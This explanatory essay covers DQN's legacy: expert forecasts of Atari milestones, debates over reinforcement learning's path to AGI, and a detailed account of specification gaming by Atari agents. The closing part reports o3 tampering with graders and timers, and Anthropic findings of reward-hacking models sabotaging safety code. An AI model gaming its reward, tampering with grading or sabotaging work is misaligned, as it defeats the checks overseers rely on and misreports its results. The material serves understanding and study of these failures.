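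In a 2016 survey, two thirds of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 10% said the first half. The median career was six years long, so for a typical respondent the second half ran from about 2013 to 2016, the years of DQN, AlphaGo and rapid gains in image recognition. The answer could partly reflect DQN's influence, but most respondents also gave it in 2022 and 2023, so researchers may tend to see recent progress as faster whenever they are surveyed.

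These forecasts are also very sensitive to wording. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away. The answers of those asked for the probability by a fixed year implied 34 years. This 17-year gap is larger than the drop in forecasts from 2022 to 2023, although that drop also appears among people who answered the same version of the question. If DQN shifted forecasts by a few years, the shift would be very hard to detect amid this variation.

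### The Atari forecasts

Grace and colleagues also asked in 2016 when 32 specific tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do them in less than a year if it chose to. Two of the tasks used DQN as their yardstick:

- Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. The 38 respondents gave this a 50% chance within 8.8 years. The question named Frostbite as a game that had given DQN trouble.
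- Outperform human novices on half of the Atari games after only 20 minutes of play. The 33 respondents gave this a 50% chance within 6.6 years. For context, the question cited DQN's results and its hundreds of hours of training.

The researchers surveyed expected AI to learn half the Atari games quickly before it mastered all of them. If Agent57 counts as mastering them all, that happened first. Even Atari 100k, a test of fast learning, allows about six times as much play as the survey question did.

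Whether Agent57 counts is disputed. Soon after DeepMind announced the agent, Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, compared it with the question's wording. The human baseline came from a professional tester for at least 49 of the games, and she saw no sign of game-specific knowledge. The main doubt was over "all Atari games", because Agent57 had played 57 and the console has hundreds. But researchers had drawn 50 of the 57 at random from 123 suitable titles, so an agent that could master those could probably master the rest with little extra work. The question also required only that a good lab could do it within a year. She concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible. Zhang and colleagues counted the milestone as met in March 2020.

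In February 2023, a researcher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities marked the same milestone as unmet in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. The scoring rule required an AI to have passed the milestone publicly. On a literal reading, Agent57 had not, because nobody had shown it playing every Atari game. Grace's reading fits the survey better, because the respondents were forecasting what a lab could do, whether or not anyone had done it. The 2023 survey did not settle the matter, because Grace and colleagues repeated all the 2016 tasks whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them.

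The choice of verdict matters a great deal for the experts' record. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The median respondent had given the Atari task a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten. The Rethink Priorities scoring looked 5.5 years ahead and rounded down to 10%. The score for that forecast is then

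$$(0.1 - 1)^2 = 0.81 \quad \text{if met}, \qquad (0.1 - 0)^2 = 0.01 \quad \text{if unmet.}$$

A straight line between the two forecasts would give 14% instead of 10%, and scores of 0.74 and 0.02, so the rounding hardly matters. The experts' average score over all 32 tasks was 0.21. Changing only the debatable Atari verdict would add 0.80/32, or 0.025, and bring the average to about 0.235. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25, so that one change would remove more than half of the experts' lead over uninformed guessing.

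### How early was Agent57?

If AI completed the task in 2020, it did so earlier than forecasters expected in 2016. Their answers give a date of 2025, 2026 or late 2033, depending on how one combines them.

Grace's figure of 2026 is the simplest, since it comes from the median answer, which was ten years. For the published survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, averaged the probabilities for each year, and found when the average reached 50%. This gives 8.8 years, or 2025. Zhang and colleagues also fitted gamma distributions but combined them differently. A gamma distribution has a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$, and its average waiting time is $k\theta$. They took the median $k$ and the median $\theta$ separately and used them to build a new curve.

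Suppose three people's curves have $(k, \theta)$ equal to (2, 4), (4, 2) and (5, 5). The curves reach 50% after 6.7, 7.3 and 23.4 years, so the median is 7.3 years. At ten years, their probabilities are 71%, 73% and 5%, which average to 50%. The median shape and median scale are both 4, but a curve with those values reaches 50% only after 14.7 years, which none of the three people forecast.

| Method | Invented example | 2016 Atari forecast |
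|---|---|---|
| Middle answer (Grace) | 7.3 years | 2026 |
| Average of the probabilities (Grace and colleagues) | 10 years | 2025 |
| Median of each parameter (Zhang and colleagues) | 14.7 years | Late 2033 |

Zhang and colleagues had good reasons for their method, because it is less sensitive to extreme answers and has forecast better in some tests. It barely changes the HLMI forecast, moving the 2016 date from 2061 to 2058, but it can evidently change a lot with only 38 people. Agent57 arrived about five years earlier than forecast under the published survey's method, and more than 13 years earlier under theirs.

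Researchers still underestimated progress on Atari in the 2019 survey, about six months before the announcement of Agent57, when they gave the milestone a 50% chance of being met by 2024. But they did not underestimate AI progress in general. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the 2016 respondents had expected about four milestones to be met by the start of 2022, and two were.

### Did progress take the route DQN suggested?

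DQN started from random weights and learned everything from reward. If that was the way to AGI, progress should have come from similar agents in increasingly rich worlds. For most of the following decade, it came instead from networks that learned to predict human text. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, had argued for something like this in 2016, comparing intelligence to a cake in which learning without labels or rewards is the cake itself and reinforcement learning is only the cherry on top. According to Prometheus Root's review of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis had bet heavily on reinforcement learning as the path to AGI, and generative AI caught his lab off guard even though Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind it.

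David Silver, who co-wrote both DQN papers, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, think the field will return to systems that learn mainly from their own experience, as DQN did. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that high-quality human data is running out in areas such as mathematics and coding, and that a system trained to imitate people cannot discover what no person knows. Further gains would have to come from agents that act over months or years and learn from the consequences. The rewards would be measurements of the world, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results, rather than people's opinions of an answer. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

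AlphaProof supports their argument about where new knowledge can come from, but it is weaker support for DQN's approach because it began with a language model and human proofs.

Yang Yue and colleagues raised a more direct objection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts, often hundreds. Reinforcement learning seemed to make the models better at finding answers they could already reach, without adding new ones. Later that year, researchers at Nvidia reported that much longer training did produce solutions the original model never found, so the limit may come more from short training runs than from the method.

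Learning from experience alone still works, but on a small scale, as in the joystick-playing robot that Javed and colleagues described in 2026. Silver and Sutton may be right that reinforcement learning will matter more and more, but in the leading language models it still depends on what those models first learned from human text.

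## What do Atari agents show about specification gaming?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving what the designers wanted. When the objective is a reward, as in DQN, researchers also call it reward hacking. In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to copying a classmate's homework to get the right answers.

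Specification gaming is easy to study in Atari games because the score is an exact objective, and anyone watching can see when an agent is collecting points without playing the game well. Few real tasks have an exact objective or make this failure so easy to see.

### Early signs in DQN's own games

In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and knocked out bricks. Google Research called this "surprisingly far-sighted" and wrote that it let DQN reach the maximum attainable score, although DQN's average score was less than half the maximum. DeepMind's team welcomed the tunnel because knocking out bricks is the point of the game. But the learning algorithm cannot distinguish a clever strategy from an exploit, since both increase its reward. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a single spectrum and admit that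 they have no objective way to separate them.

DQN also trained on a different objective from the score that DeepMind reported. Reward clipping counted every gain as +1, which gave the agent a reason to prefer many small gains to one large one. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where they put a pellet at 25 points and a ghost at up to 1,600:

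- Ten pellets earn 250 points, which clipping turns into a reward of 10.
- One ghost can earn 1,600 points, which clipping turns into a reward of 1.

The clipped agent therefore values the pellets ten times as highly, although they bring less than a sixth of the points.

Van Hasselt and colleagues then removed clipping from Double DQN and instead rescaled the training targets automatically. The new agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. Over 57 games, however, the median difference was only 0.4%, because large losses on some games offset large gains on others. In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent quickly shot a mothership, which earned many points and took the agent to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. Both agents considered only the next dozen or so seconds, so the unclipped agent was probably too short-sighted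 to benefit from its more accurate reward.

Clipped rewards were thus the wrong objective, but often a useful one. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), counting rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. In other tasks, clipping can lead an agent to a worse strategy, according to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

The 2013 DQN paper described earlier programs that exploited design flaws in several Atari games. These programs evolved a separate network for each game by practising on exactly repeatable sequences of play. Mnih and colleagues doubted that the exploits would still work if random disturbances were added to the games.

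Stuart Russell raised a more serious possibility in a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine. He thought it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal of increasing the score. But a machine might instead change whatever produces the score, for example by opening the console and altering it. Researchers call this wireheading. DQN could not do this, he said, because it could act only inside the game and had no robot arm. Its objective gave it no reason to avoid tampering with the score.

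### The best-known cases

Popular accounts often present the following cases as things that DQN did. Only the last group involved a descendant of DQN.

| Game | Learning method | Connection to DQN |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners (2016) | Reinforcement learning; OpenAI did not name the algorithm | Unknown, and not an Atari game |
| Road Runner (2017) | A3C | A different algorithm |
| Q*bert (2018) | Evolution strategies | Same network layout, different learning method |
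| Pong with a learned reward (2017) | A2C, a variant of A3C | A different algorithm |
| Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye with a learned reward (2018) | Q-learning that starts from human demonstrations | A direct descendant |

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as an extra reward to help the agent learn, but OpenAI describes them as the game's scoring system and attributes the problem to the mistaken assumption that a high score meant good racing.

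In Road Runner, the player earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote chasing them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to get killed at a precise moment on level 1. This makes them repeat part of the level, where they earn more than they would on level 2, which takes a long time to master.

The two cases look alike but have different causes. The Road Runner agent was also bad at increasing its score, since an agent that mastered level 2 would earn more by staying alive. The boat would have lost points by racing properly, so no amount of extra training on the same score would have fixed its behavior.

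Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found two exploits in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. Their method, evolution strategies, doesn't estimate Q-values. It makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, has each play one game, and moves the network's weights towards those of the 50 highest-scoring copies. One agent trained this way stopped trying to finish the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat this over and over.

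The other exploit relied on a bug. After finishing the first level, the agent hopped about seemingly at random, the platforms began to blink, and the game awarded close to a million points, roughly 70 times the human tester's average. The trick was unreliable, and 22 of the 30 test games ended with a low score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved this way.

DQN would have been unlikely to learn the jumping trick, because its training treated each lost life as the end of the game, so an extra life had no benefit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let training continue after a death so that an agent could learn strategies spanning several lives. They also left rewards unclipped, and noticed that their agents sometimes chased large rewards at the expense of the game's main objective. In Alien, one agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the enemies' spawn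 point to kill them for points, but it could not detect when its invincibility ended.

### When people supply the reward

One way to avoid a faulty score is to learn the reward from people's judgements of short clips, as Christiano and colleagues did. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two clips a person would prefer. If its rewards for the moments in two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

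$$P(\text{first clip preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the first clip should win about 73% of the time. The agent then trains on the reward model's output, without access to the game's score.

This can go wrong if the judgements stop too early. In one test by Christiano and colleagues, a program judged clips using the true score, but only at the start of training. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence. The early clips came from unskilled play, so the reward model had learned only part of what matters in Pong.

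In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents based on DQN would exploit a learned reward model. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. Predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly.

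Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent reward hacking when they kept collecting human judgements during training, since annotators could mark down an exploit once it became common. However, some annotators favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this trapped agents in repetitive, pointless behaviour.

### From a list of examples to a general argument

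By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. They argued that an exploit is a good sign when comparing learning algorithms, because the agent has found a new way to achieve its objective. By that standard, the million points in Q*bert are an excellent result. But they saw the same ability as a problem for someone who wants a machine to do a job in the world.

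They also argued that the problem is likely to grow as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. The Atari evidence is mixed. In Q*bert, none of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' three runs averaged more than 8,000 points with the shorter training time, but with five times as much training, the best run averaged 263,242 by exploiting the bug. In Road Runner, a better player would have abandoned the exploit. More capable agents are likely to drop exploits that only make up for poor play, and to find more of those that earn the highest reward.

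The list shows that specification gaming takes many forms, but not how common it is, because nobody collects examples of agents that behaved as intended. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested agents more systematically, using small artificial worlds with a visible reward and a separate hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, and A2C both learned to earn the visible reward but did badly on the hidden measure, as expected, since neither had any way to learn about it. The test shows that ordinary reinforcement learning does not correct a bad objective, but it provides little evidence of how often people choose one.

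### Are these just bugs in old games?

One objection is that these failures were bugs or careless rewards, and easy to fix. OpenAI could have rewarded the boat for progress around the course, and it suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough. Continued feedback also worked for Ibarz and colleagues.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying fault is a false assumption by the designer, and that designers make many false assumptions about the real world too. For instance, a traffic management system might discover a security hole in the routing software that its designers never considered.

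Fixes for specification gaming can also fail, as one did in Road Runner. Saunders and colleagues had a person block the agent's fatal moves on level 1 for four and a half hours, then trained a network to do the blocking. The network stopped the usual exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It went to the top right corner of the screen and waited there for the Coyote, apparently because the network did not detect the danger in that unusual position. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data and retrained the network, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, though not to zero.

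That repair was easy to make, so the objection is largely right about Atari. But a repair depends on someone noticing the exploit, which is easy when a boat is on fire and going in circles. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging the attempt. Advanced AI systems do work that is much harder to check at a glance.

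Language models now provide more direct evidence of specification gaming than games can. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 two sets of software tasks and looked for cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broad set of tasks and in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks. A likely reason for the gap is that o3 could see the full scoring code in the research tasks. In one of them, it was supposed to make a calculation run faster. Instead, it found and returned the answer the grading program had already computed, and interfered with the timer.

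This is close to what Russell said DQN could not do. The model was working on the same computer as the program that graded it, so it needed no robot arm. Newer models have replaced o3, and these percentages do not apply to them, but the results show that the problem also occurs outside old games and simulators.

In other ways Atari is a poor guide to language models. An Atari agent usually discovers an exploit by trial and error over millions of frames, while o3 could find one within a single task by reading the code. The Atari agent also has no concept of what its designers wanted. When METR asked o3 whether its cheating matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. Failure to understand the task therefore does not explain o3's cheating, though it is the most natural explanation for the boat's behavior.

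Learning an exploit can also change how a language model behaves on unrelated tasks, whereas an agent that learns to jump off platforms in Q*bert is no danger in any other game. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When asked to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had chosen conditions that made cheating likely, so this figure is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary models.

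They also found a remedy that has no equivalent in Atari. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of its misbehaviour elsewhere disappeared.
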